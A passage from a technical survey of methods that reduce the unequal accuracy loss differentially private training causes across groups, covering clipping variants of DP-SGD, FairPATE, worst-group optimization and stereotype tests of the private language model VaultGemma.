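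A fairer comparison would also give DP-SGD the public data that PATE uses. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) did this by pretraining the DP-SGD model on PATE's public dataset, using versions of both methods that let people choose different privacy levels. On MNIST, PATE was 97% accurate and DP-SGD 96%. On SVHN, DP-SGD reached 74–75% and PATE only 63–66%, probably because each teacher had too little data for the harder task. These figures measure overall accuracy, so it remains unknown whether PATE would still do better on a rare digit if both methods had the same public data.

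## Changes to DP-SGD that aim to undo the widening

Several researchers have modified DP-SGD so that private training lowers accuracy by about the same amount for every group. By this standard, a method succeeds if the private model's accuracy gap between groups is no wider than the non-private model's, even if the non-private model was already unfair. Most of these methods change how the algorithm clips gradients. Some require the developer to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, and developers may not be allowed to collect that information.

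### A clipping threshold for each group

Raising the clipping threshold for everyone also adds more noise. DPSGD-F, a method by Xu and colleagues, instead sets a separate threshold for each group and updates it at every step.

1. For each group, count how many gradients in the batch are longer than a base threshold C₀ and how many are not.
2. Add noise to the counts.
3. Set the threshold for group k to C₀ · (1 + p_k/p), where p_k is the noisy share of the group's gradients that are longer than C₀, and p is the same share for the whole batch.
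4. Clip each gradient to its group's threshold, add up the results, and add noise in proportion to the highest threshold.

Suppose C₀ is 1 and 40% of all gradients in the batch are longer than 1. A group in which 80% of the gradients are longer than 1 gets a threshold of 3, and a group in which 20% are longer gets a threshold of 1.5.

The algorithm needs a group label for every training record. One person can change a count by at most one, so Xu and colleagues could add a lot of noise, and the counts account for only about 0.01 of the total ε.

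The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost compared with ordinary training. The dataset was MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8, and ε was 6.55. Reweighting is a simpler method that gives more weight to examples from small groups.

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, threshold 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, threshold 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
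| DP-SGD, threshold 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| DPSGD-F, base threshold 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

DPSGD-F recovered about 64 of the 68 percentage points of accuracy that the digit 8 had lost, and it also helped the digit 2. Reweighting made the accuracy losses equal, but only by doubling the loss on the 2. The best comparison for DPSGD-F is DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of 3, because the highest group threshold in DPSGD-F was also close to 3 and both methods should therefore add about the same amount of noise. In that comparison, the 8 still lost 16 points less under DPSGD-F, probably because DPSGD-F clipped the other digits' gradients more, which turned the batch gradient back towards the 8.

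DPSGD-F also reduced the losses on the census data. On the Dutch data, which had 30,000 men and 10,000 women, it cut the women's loss from 24.0 points to 4.4 and the men's from 8.6 to 2.8. Reweighting overcorrected on the same data, where men lost 14.2 points and women gained 2.5. On Adult, where men lose more despite being the larger group, reweighting had no effect, but DPSGD-F cut the men's loss from 7.4 points to 2.9.

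DPSGD-F did less well in a later test by Esipova and colleagues, who ran it on MNIST with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but a smaller network. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on the 8s and 8.5 points on the 2s, so the gap still widened by 16.4 points.

Some of these experiments may also have added too little noise. Esipova and colleagues say they used DPSGD-F as implemented in Xu and colleagues' code, and the algorithm they print adds noise in proportion to C₀ instead of the highest threshold. If the highest threshold is three times C₀, the algorithm adds only a third of the noise that the reported ε requires. They also write that the noise depends on the highest threshold, so the printed formula may be a mistake. If the formula does match the code, and Xu and colleagues used that code for their own experiments, some of DPSGD-F's advantage came from weaker privacy.

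The counts are also unreliable for very small groups. An average batch in the MNIST experiment had about two images of the digit 8, but the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold for that digit depended mostly on chance in any one batch. Larger batches would make the counts more reliable.

### Penalties for unequal harm

Tran and colleagues kept a single threshold and added two penalties to the loss, one for each part of their formula for excessive risk. The first penalty concerns clipping:

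|⟨g_a − g_b, ḡ_B − g_B⟩|,

where g_a and g_b are the average gradients of the two groups, and g_B and ḡ_B are the batch gradient before and after clipping. The penalty is zero if clipping changes nothing or affects both groups equally. In the earlier invented batch of 254 majority and 2 minority examples, with their gradients at right angles, it would be 0.70.

The second penalty concerns noise, which does more harm to groups whose loss has high curvature. Curvature is expensive to calculate for a large model, so Tran and colleagues replaced it with a measure of closeness to the decision boundary. In the version that Esipova and colleagues print, this measure is

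½ · [f_a(1 − f_a) + f_b(1 − f_b)],

where f_a and f_b are the average probabilities that the model gives to a positive outcome in each group. This is a poor measure of closeness to the boundary. If a lender's model confidently approves half of a group and confidently refuses the other half, the average is 0.5 and the group's part of the penalty is at its maximum, although nobody is near the boundary. It falls to zero only if the model confidently gives everyone in the group the same decision.

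The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD also does not cover the algorithm as printed. The proof assumes that a person's record affects only their own gradient, but both penalties use batch averages without any noise, so removing one person's record can change everyone else's gradient.

The penalties gave mixed results when Esipova and colleagues tested them. On Adult, they reduced the difference in excessive risk between men and women from 0.17 to 0.05, but the accuracy gap widened by 7.9 points instead of 6.9. On the Dutch data, the accuracy gap widened by only 1.4 points instead of 3.4, but the difference in excessive risk rose from 0.018 to 0.026. The method needs group labels, and the published code handles only two groups and two possible outcomes. Esipova and colleagues could not get it to work even with a small image network.

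### Scaling all gradients together

Esipova and colleagues looked for a method that keeps the direction of the batch gradient and does not need group labels. They started from DPSGD-Global, which Bu and colleagues designed in 2021 to help private training converge. It discards any gradient longer than Z, a limit that few gradients should exceed, and multiplies the rest by C₀/Z. If it discards none, the batch gradient becomes shorter but keeps its direction.

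Their version, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, makes two changes. It clips gradients longer than Z to length C₀ instead of discarding them, since long gradients often come from small groups. It also adjusts Z after every step:

Z ← Z · exp(b − 0.1),

where b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than τZ, and τ is a constant between 0.7 and 1 in their experiments. Z falls by about 10% if no gradients are longer than τZ, and rises if more than 10% are. The estimate is so noisy that it leaves ε unchanged to three significant figures.

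The table shows by how many percentage points each private method widened the accuracy gap, averaged over five runs. The groups are the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, people with and without glasses in CelebA, and men and women in the census data.

| Method | Group labels | MNIST | CelebA | Adult | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Not needed | 48.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| DPSGD-F | Needed | 16.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
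| Penalties for unequal harm | Needed | Not tested | Not tested | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| DPSGD-Global | Not needed | 14.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | Not needed | 12.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt did best on all four datasets. On MNIST, it raised accuracy on the digit 8 from 26.3% to 65.5%. Accuracy without privacy was 84.3%. It was also significantly more accurate overall than DPSGD-F.

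However, at any given step, DPSGD-Global-Adapt is equivalent to DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of Z and a different learning rate. Multiplying gradients by C₀/Z and adding noise in proportion to C₀ gives exactly the same update as clipping at Z, adding noise in proportion to Z, and multiplying the learning rate by C₀/Z. On MNIST, Z started at 50, while the DP-SGD model used a threshold of 1 throughout. Xu and colleagues had already recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digit 8 by raising the threshold, so DP-SGD with a well-chosen threshold might have come much closer to the new method.

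The rule for adjusting Z also does not protect a group that makes up much less than 10% of the data. In the invented batch, the two minority gradients have length 10 and the 254 majority gradients have length 0.8. If Z starts at 50 and τ is 1, Z falls at every step, because two of 256 gradients is far less than 10%. If the gradients stayed the same, Z would fall below 0.8 after about 44 steps, and the algorithm would again clip the minority's gradients to less than a tenth of their length.

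### A re-test of DPSGD-Global-Adapt

Demelius and colleagues tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt on their six datasets at ε = 5. They compared it with DP-SGD twice, first with settings copied from the best non-private model and then with each private method tuned separately.

DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two datasets in each comparison. With copied settings, these were Adult, where the gap fell only from 12.0 points to 11.8, and CelebA, where it fell from 9.1 to 8.4. With tuned settings, they were CelebA and MNIST:

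| Dataset | Gap, non-private | Gap, tuned DP-SGD | Gap, tuned DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 36.3 | 25.6 |

The method removed about a third of the widening on CelebA and two fifths of it on MNIST. This is useful, but far less than the near-complete removal that Esipova and colleagues reported on the census data. The 2022 study used one fixed combination of settings for each method and dataset, and its DP-SGD model had learned little on Adult, so a large improvement was easy.

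Across the full range of settings, the method seldom did harm, and it did better than DP-SGD more often than not on Adult, CelebA and the employment data. On COMPAS it mostly made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and on MNIST it occasionally widened the gap. Demelius and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD but not a reliable way to undo the widening.

Their search included no clipping threshold above 1 for DP-SGD, so it doesn't show whether DP-SGD with a higher threshold would match DPSGD-Global-Adapt on CelebA and MNIST.

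### A lower limit on the threshold

In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that adjust the clipping threshold during training can harm the groups they should help. As the model learns the majority's examples, the gradients of those examples shrink. The threshold falls too, so the algorithm clips more and more from the gradients of examples that the model still gets wrong.

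They demonstrate this with a simple task, without privacy noise, in which an algorithm estimates the mean of a set of numbers. 60% of the numbers are close to 0 and 40% are close to 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Each number pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the estimate. The algorithm lowers the threshold whenever fewer than half of the pulls exceed it. When the estimate is near 0, only the 40% of numbers near 1 pull hard, so the threshold keeps falling until each of them pulls no harder than each number near 0. The estimate then goes to 0 because more of the numbers are near 0.

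Their remedy, bounded adaptive clipping, sets a minimum threshold C_min:

C ← max(C_min, C · exp(η · (b − γ))).

Here b is the noisy share of gradients longer than τC, γ is the target share, and η controls how fast the threshold changes. The method does not require group labels. The noise in the count is ten times the noise multiplier for the gradients, so the count increases the privacy loss as much as reducing the gradient noise by about 0.5% would.

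Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on MNIST with about 600 images of the digit 8, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten equally common classes of clothing. One of the methods, automatic clipping, rescales all gradients to nearly the same length, so it has no threshold to tune. In the invented batch, it would reduce the minority's share of the total pull from 9% to 0.8%. The table gives a small network's accuracy on its worst class, averaged over ten runs.

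| Dataset and ε | Fixed threshold | Adaptive, no minimum | Automatic clipping | Adaptive, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 70.1% |
| MNIST, ε = 2 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 4 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | 39.4% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 2 | 47.6% | 35.8% | 41.5% | 59.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4 | 41.7% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |

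The minimum threshold helped in every case, including on Fashion-MNIST, where the worst class is hard to recognise but not rare. Average accuracy across the classes was about the same or slightly higher. The results for Fashion-MNIST are less certain, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points.

A larger network still had low accuracy on its worst digit at strict privacy, even with this method. ResNet-18, trained from scratch on MNIST at ε = 1, reached only 11.1% accuracy on that digit with the minimum threshold, compared with 3.5% for a fixed threshold.

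The comparison with adaptive clipping without a minimum is probably too favourable to the new method. Zhao and colleagues set γ = 0.5 and τ = 2.5, so the threshold settles at about 40% of the median gradient length, with half of the gradients more than 2.5 times as long as the threshold. Esipova and colleagues aimed for about 10% of gradients longer than τZ, with τ at most 1, which gives a much higher threshold. Their version also has no minimum, but it should be slower to suppress a small group. The comparison with a fixed threshold is more informative because Zhao and colleagues tuned both the threshold and the learning rate for it.

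On the census data, the minimum made little difference. At ε = 0.1 on Adult, accuracy with the minimum was 92.1% for women and 80.5% for men, compared with 91.9% and 80.3% for a fixed threshold. On the Adult and Dutch data, none of the differences from a fixed threshold was statistically significant. The study compares private methods only with one another, so it does not show how much of the widening remains.

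Choosing the minimum takes extra training runs, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a private random search and included its privacy loss in ε. On MNIST at a total ε of 1.7, which allowed few trials, automatic clipping did best, with 52.6% accuracy on the worst digit compared with 40.2% for the new method. At a total ε of 2.9, the new method did best, with 73.2% compared with 69.5% for a fixed threshold. They also tried a minimum of 0.1 everywhere, which avoids this part of the search. With the small network, this setting beat the three other methods on the worst class in all six cases in the table, though by less than a tuned minimum did.

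### Two methods called FairDP

Two different methods are called FairDP. One is by Liu and colleagues, and in their survey Yao and Juarez find its guarantee unclear. The other, from *FairDP* (2023) by Khang Tran and colleagues, is designed to certify that a private model meets a fairness standard. It gives each group its own clipping and noise settings, so it needs group labels.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method of Khang Tran and colleagues on the Adult and Dutch datasets. The method came closer to demographic parity than any of the clipping methods, but its accuracy was substantially lower, and lower accuracy can produce parity by itself.

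## Training private models directly for fairness

Because the non-private model may itself be unfair, several researchers have made fairness a goal of private training instead of trying to match that model. Earlier methods limit differences between groups, while more recent ones try to raise accuracy for the group where it is lowest.

### Private equalized odds

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) starts from a legal problem. Lenders face demands not to discriminate by race, but US law bars them from using race to develop credit-scoring models. A regulator that holds data on race could help train the model, and cryptography could hide the data from the lender during training, but the finished model might still reveal it. A support vector machine, for example, contains some of its training records, so it could expose those people's race. Differential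 privacy for the race attribute prevents this, although the lender could still guess a person's race from correlated facts such as their postcode.

Their first algorithm adjusts the decisions of a finished model.

1. Train an ordinary model without using race.
2. Count the training records with each combination of prediction, race and true label, and add noise to the counts.
3. For each race and each original prediction, use the noisy counts to find the probability of a positive decision that roughly equalises both kinds of error across groups with the fewest mistakes.

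The noise can leave the error rates further apart than the developer intended. With probability 1 − β, the extra difference between two groups is at most

8 ln(4k/β) / (nε − 4 ln(4k/β)),

where k is the number of groups and n is the number of people with the relevant true label in the smaller group. For two groups, ε = 1 and 95% certainty, this is 0.8 percentage points if n is 5,000, 8.5 points if n is 500, and 51 points if n is 100. The guarantee is therefore of little use for small groups.

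This algorithm also needs to know each person's race whenever it makes a decision, which may be illegal. The second algorithm needs race only in training. It runs a repeated game in which an "Auditor" raises the penalty on unequal error rates and a "Learner" chooses a classifier with few errors and low penalties. The algorithm adds noise to both players' steps, and the final model picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. Without privacy, more rounds bring the result closer to the best fair classifier. With a fixed privacy budget, more rounds also require more noise in each round, so they may not help.

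The accuracy guarantee assumes that the Learner finds a nearly optimal classifier in every round. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) notes that developers often use heuristics for this step.

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) extends the adjustment of finished predictions to models that predict numbers, such as a community's rate of violent crime. The researchers tested the method on the true crime rates instead of a model's predictions, so their results show how much privacy and fairness reduce accuracy, but not how well the method works with an imperfect model.

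### Penalties that grow while the model is unfair

Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, brought a similar idea to neural networks. Their method minimises

average loss + Σ λ_i · |violation_i|,

where each violation is the difference between some statistic for one group and for the whole population. Training alternates between updating the model and raising each λ in proportion to the violation that remains, so a persistent violation becomes more and more costly.

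Only the fairness violations depend on group membership, so the method clips and adds noise to the measured violations and to the part of the gradient that comes from them. It leaves the rest of training unchanged. This protects people's group membership but none of their other data.

The amount of noise needed depends on the size of the smallest group in the batch. If that group has b members, changing one person's group can alter the gradient of the penalties by at most 2Cλ_max/(b − 1), where C is the clipping threshold and λ_max is the highest penalty weight allowed. A batch with 2 members of the smallest group therefore needs 50 times as much noise as a batch with 51.

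The table compares an ordinary neural network with the private method at ε = 1. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and fairness measure | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | Gap, ordinary | Gap, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 84.8 | 79.9 | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Adult, equalized odds | 84.8 | 84.1 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Adult, accuracy parity | 84.8 | 78.2 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
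| Bank marketing, five age groups, equalized odds | 80.7 | 82.3 | 27.1 | 29.7 |

The private method was much fairer than the ordinary network on the Adult data, but it failed to equalise error rates across the five age groups in the bank data, where the smallest group made up 8% of the records. Tran and colleagues also compared their method with one that applies randomised response to group membership. Their method did better in 27 of 30 comparisons of accuracy or fairness, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Fairness got worse when some people withheld their group membership.

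Surprisingly, a larger ε slightly lowered accuracy. With less noise the method enforces the fairness constraints more exactly, and the constraints themselves reduce accuracy.

The accuracy parity result on Adult shows that the accuracy gap between groups can narrow without either group benefiting. If women remained the group with higher accuracy, the figures imply that accuracy fell by about 5 points for men and 10 for women, so the gap narrowed because women lost more.

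### FairPATE and FairDP-SGD

In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that society, rather than engineers, should choose the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy. They train many models and plot the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on one of the three goals and at least as good on the other two. A regulator could then choose a point on the frontier. They measure fairness by demographic parity, where γ is the largest allowed difference in prediction rates between a group and everyone else.

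The stage at which a developer enforces fairness affects privacy. If a developer discards some private records to balance two groups before private training, adding one person can change which other records the developer keeps. For one such procedure, the proven privacy guarantee weakens from ε to about 2ε if the balance is exact, and to about 3ε if γ = 0.1.

Their method FairPATE avoids this cost by enforcing fairness when PATE's teacher models vote on public examples.

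1. Skip the example if the highest vote count, plus noise, is below a threshold.
2. Otherwise, choose the label with the highest noisy count.
3. Skip the example if this label would push the group's rate of that label more than γ above everyone else's.
4. Otherwise, give the example and its label to the student model.

The third step begins only after the group has received a minimum number of labels. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the teachers have so far approved 35 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Approving the next man would raise the men's rate to 35.6%, which is 5.6 points above the women's, so FairPATE would skip him. If the teachers refused him instead, FairPATE would accept the label. This check uses only public examples and labels that already contain noise, so it adds nothing to ε. The student model applies the same rule when it is used, so it declines to answer some questions.

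FairDP-SGD, the counterpart for DP-SGD, adds a penalty for demographic disparity to each example's loss. It calculates the penalty on public data, so the penalty does not add to ε either. However, it clips the gradients after adding the penalty, so clipping can weaken the penalty. The method also leaves queries unanswered if answering them would break the limit on disparity.

On UTKFace, where the models predicted gender and race was the group, FairPATE answered 84% of queries at ε = 3 and γ = 0.05. Relaxing γ to 0.1 raised the share answered to 89% and increased accuracy by 1.5%. At a required disparity of 0.01, FairPATE was 83.8% accurate and answered 78% of queries at ε = 8.65, while FairDP-SGD was 81.2% accurate and answered 72% at ε = 8.

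Yaghini and colleagues conclude that FairPATE performs better than FairDP-SGD, especially at larger values of ε. Their results on ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, are an exception. At ε = 1 and a disparity of 0.1, FairDP-SGD was 88.8% accurate and FairPATE 73.8%, and both methods classified every input. FairPATE needed ε = 2.87 to match FairDP-SGD's accuracy.

The unanswered questions are a drawback because a lender whose model gives no answer on 22% of applications still has to decide them, and the guarantee does not cover those decisions.

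The frontiers for UTKFace and FairFace, two face datasets used for the same task, had very similar shapes. The researchers suggest that a regulator could therefore set limits using a similar public dataset, without seeing a company's private data.

### Worst-group optimization

A method that only closes gaps can succeed by harming the better-served group. Worst-group optimization removes that incentive, because harming a better-served group does nothing for the worst-off one. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

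min_θ max_λ Σ λ_g · L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss of group g, and the group weights λ_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model is only as good as its result for that group. Group DRO, which Hansen and colleagues combined with private training, has the same objective.

In practice, the group weights change gradually. At each update, the algorithm multiplies λ_g by e^(η·L_g), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.5, one update raises the second group's weight from 50% to 60%. After five updates with the same losses, it would be 88%. A private version clips the losses and adds noise to them before updating the weights.

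Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, made the first formal study of this problem under differential privacy. For groups with n records each and a model with d parameters, one of their algorithms brings the worst group's expected loss to within roughly

1/√n + √d/(nε)

of the lowest achievable value, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term applies even without privacy, and the second is the cost of privacy. With 10,000 records per group and ε = 1, the first term is 0.01. The second is 0.001 for a model with 100 parameters and 0.1 for one with a million.

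When all groups have the same fixed size, no private algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The proof requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks, and real groups are rarely the same size.

### Why clipping can cancel the group weights

A simple way to give a small group more influence is to multiply its gradients. To match the objective, the algorithm multiplies each gradient from group g by

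λ_g · N/n_g,

where N is the size of the dataset and n_g the size of the group. DP-SGD must clip after this step, since otherwise one person could have too much influence, and clipping may undo the multiplication.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 100 of them from a minority. The two groups have equal weights, the clipping threshold is 1, and every gradient has length 1. A batch of 200 contains about 2 minority and 198 majority examples. The multiplier is 50 for the minority and about 0.5 for the majority.

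| | Minority's pull | Majority's pull | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group weights | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Group weights, before clipping | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Group weights, after clipping | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Clipping shrinks the norm of each minority gradient from 50 back to 1. The group weights still double the minority's share of the update, but only by halving the majority's contribution. The minority's contribution is no larger relative to the noise.

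### How ASC works

Max Cairney-Leeming, Amartya Sanyal and Christoph Lampert propose an algorithm called ASC in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*. It changes how many examples it draws from each group instead of multiplying gradients.

1. Divide the batch according to the group weights. If a group's weight is 0.5, half of the batch comes from that group.
2. Set a separate clipping threshold for each group, as high as the privacy budget for one step allows.
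3. Clip each gradient to its group's threshold, add up the gradients from all groups, add noise once, and update the model.
4. From time to time, update the group weights using clipped and noisy losses.

The separate thresholds are necessary because drawing heavily from a small group weakens its members' privacy. In the invented dataset, equal weights would put 100 examples from each group in every batch, so every minority record would take part in every step, but only about 1% of majority records would. ASC therefore gives the minority a lower threshold, so that the same noise gives both groups the same privacy guarantee.

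Drawing from every group at each step also makes the updates steadier. The main method that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues adapted from Zhou and Bassily picks one group at each step, using the group weights as probabilities. On MNIST, random variation from sampling was about 100 times smaller with ASC than with this method.

### Comparison at ε = 1

The researchers tested ASC on three datasets. In MNIST, with about 90% of the 8s removed, each digit was a group. On CelebA, a pretrained network predicted gender, and the groups were blond men, blond women and other men and women. The third dataset, used for detecting fraud, contained bank account applications grouped by whether they were fraudulent and whether the applicant was above or below 50.

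The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Average" is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies. "Loss reweighting" multiplies gradients as described above. The last two rows are versions of Zhou and Bassily's method, one with equal batches for every group and one with batches proportional to group size.

| Method | MNIST, worst group | MNIST, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Bank fraud, worst group | Bank fraud, average |
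|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2 | 86.3 | 64.4 | 75.9 | 46.3 | 57.8 |
| Loss reweighting | 62.8 | 74.7 | 28.3 | 72.5 | 44.9 | 56.2 |
| DP-SGD | 20.4 | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5 | 81.6 | 8.8 | 50.9 | 3.8 | 49.5 |
| Single group, equal batches | 1.3 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 51.2 | 39.9 | 53.7 |
| Single group, proportional batches | 7.5 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 64.2 | 35.7 | 54.3 |

ASC had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, and its average accuracy was also the highest. Its lead was largest on CelebA, where ASC beat the next best method by 30 points. On the fraud data, its lead over loss reweighting was smaller than the variation between runs.

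Random guessing would be right about half the time for every group on CelebA and on the fraud data. On CelebA, only ASC was more accurate than that on its worst group. On the fraud data, no method was, though some did better than DP-SGD, which labelled almost every application as honest and so missed nearly all the fraud.

DPSGD-F, which sets a clipping threshold for each group, did worse than plain DP-SGD on MNIST and CelebA. It did much better on MNIST when ε was above 1, which fits Xu and colleagues' good results at ε = 6.55. ASC still had the highest worst-group accuracy on MNIST across the tested range of ε = 0.1 to 5, and loss reweighting came second. All the methods did poorly at the strictest privacy settings.

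Unequal group sizes caused problems for Zhou and Bassily's method. CelebA has only 1,387 training images of blond men, so when every group has the same batch size of 256, one batch includes 18% of them. The privacy calculation also has to cover the case where every step picks this group. The noise multiplier was 570, compared with about 5 for DP-SGD. Making batch sizes proportional to group sizes lowered it to 5.6, but a batch of blond men then had only about two images.

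The comparison may make DP-SGD look worse than it is. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each method but used a single clipping threshold for DP-SGD on each dataset. On MNIST the threshold was 1. Xu and colleagues also found that DP-SGD did badly on the 8s at that setting, but a higher threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the reported ε also excludes the privacy loss from tuning.

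They did not train non-private models for comparison, but ASC's accuracy is well below what such models usually achieve. ASC reached 75.2% on its worst digit. In Esipova and colleagues' experiments, a non-private network of the same design reached 84.3% on the scarce digit 8, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' non-private model reached 97%.

Privacy alone probably does not explain ASC's low accuracy on CelebA. ASC was 64.4% accurate for the worst of the four groups, while Hansen and colleagues' private Group DRO model at ε ≈ 1 was at least 81.7% accurate for the worst of the same groups, calculated from its overall accuracy and gap. Their model predicted hair colour and ASC predicted gender, so the tasks may differ in difficulty, but better training might improve ASC's result considerably.

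### Group membership and very small groups

ASC needs a group label for every training record, but not for the people the finished model assesses. Its privacy guarantee covers replacing one person's record with another's from the same group, so it protects a person's other data but not their group membership. The methods of Jagielski and colleagues and of Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck mainly protect group membership instead of the other data.

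This gap in protection is serious when group membership reveals sensitive facts. In the fraud experiment, a person's group records whether their application was fraudulent and whether they are over 50, so the guarantee protects neither fact.

Very small groups still have little influence. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues point out that, over a long training run with a fixed privacy budget, the best clipping threshold is inversely proportional to the share of a group included in each batch. Doubling that share halves the threshold, so the group's maximum influence stays the same. This maximum is proportional to the number of records in the group, whatever the group's weight.

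In the invented dataset, the maximum combined influence of the 100 minority records is therefore 1/99 that of the 9,900 majority records. ASC can still help, because the majority's gradients usually shrink far below their threshold as the model learns, and a larger sample of the minority gives a steadier gradient direction. But if the majority's gradients stay large, or the minority has very few records, the majority's gradients or the noise can still outweigh the minority's gradients.

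## Language models and synthetic data

Most of the evidence about privacy and fairness comes from classifiers, so Yao and Juarez limited their survey to them. A model that generates text or data has no single right answer for each person, so researchers cannot simply compare accuracy by group. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2019 experiment with Reddit users avoided this problem by scoring next-word predictions for each user. Later studies of language models mostly examine what a model writes about different groups, and their results conflict.

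### What stereotype tests measure

Three common tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to different sentences. StereoSet provides a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete a text. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. WinoBias pairs sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun linked to an occupation is male or female. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 counts as neutral. A fourth test, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, including some questions that cannot be answered from the text provided.

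A model that has learned nothing would also have a stereotype score of about 50. StereoSet tries to correct for this by combining the stereotype score S with M, the percentage of cases in which the model ranks at least one of the two meaningful options above the unrelated one:

combined score = M × min(S, 100 − S)/50.

The correction is weak. A model that ranked the three options at random would have M = 66.7 and S = 50, for a combined score of 66.7. That is higher than the 65.0 that Gemma 2 2B, a capable non-private model from Google, scored on one part of StereoSet.

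Toxicity classifiers have a similar problem. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024), Islam, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments at ε between 0.5 and 9. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, the share of toxic comments that the model caught fell from 80.9% without privacy to 64.2% at ε = 0.5. Equalized odds improved. For comments that mention Black people, the score rose from 0.777 to 0.901, where 1 means the same error rates as for other comments. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model catching fewer toxic comments about almost every group, which brought the rates closer together.

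Islam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that private training increased bias, because the AUC within each group's comments fell. This is only partly convincing, since the overall AUC also fell, by 0.074 on Jigsaw and 0.065 on a second dataset. On each dataset, the drop was larger than the overall drop for three of the six groups and smaller for the other three.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so it protects repeated documents less. In a test on about a million training samples, the researchers found no sign that the model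 had memorised any of them.

They did not report any test of social bias. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, only warns that models trained on large datasets can reflect social and cultural biases.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma with two non-private models. Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but from a newer family, and Gemma 2 2B is a model from VaultGemma's own family that is twice as large. The table gives their stereotype scores.

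| Test | Number of items | VaultGemma, ε = 2 | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 2,106 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 2,123 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 396 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 396 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma was closest to neutral on the first four tests. Its lead over Gemma 3 on StereoSet may be due to chance, but the differences on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias type 1 probably are not. VaultGemma was further from neutral than Gemma 3 on the CrowS-Pairs items about disability, scoring 64.4 compared with 61.0.

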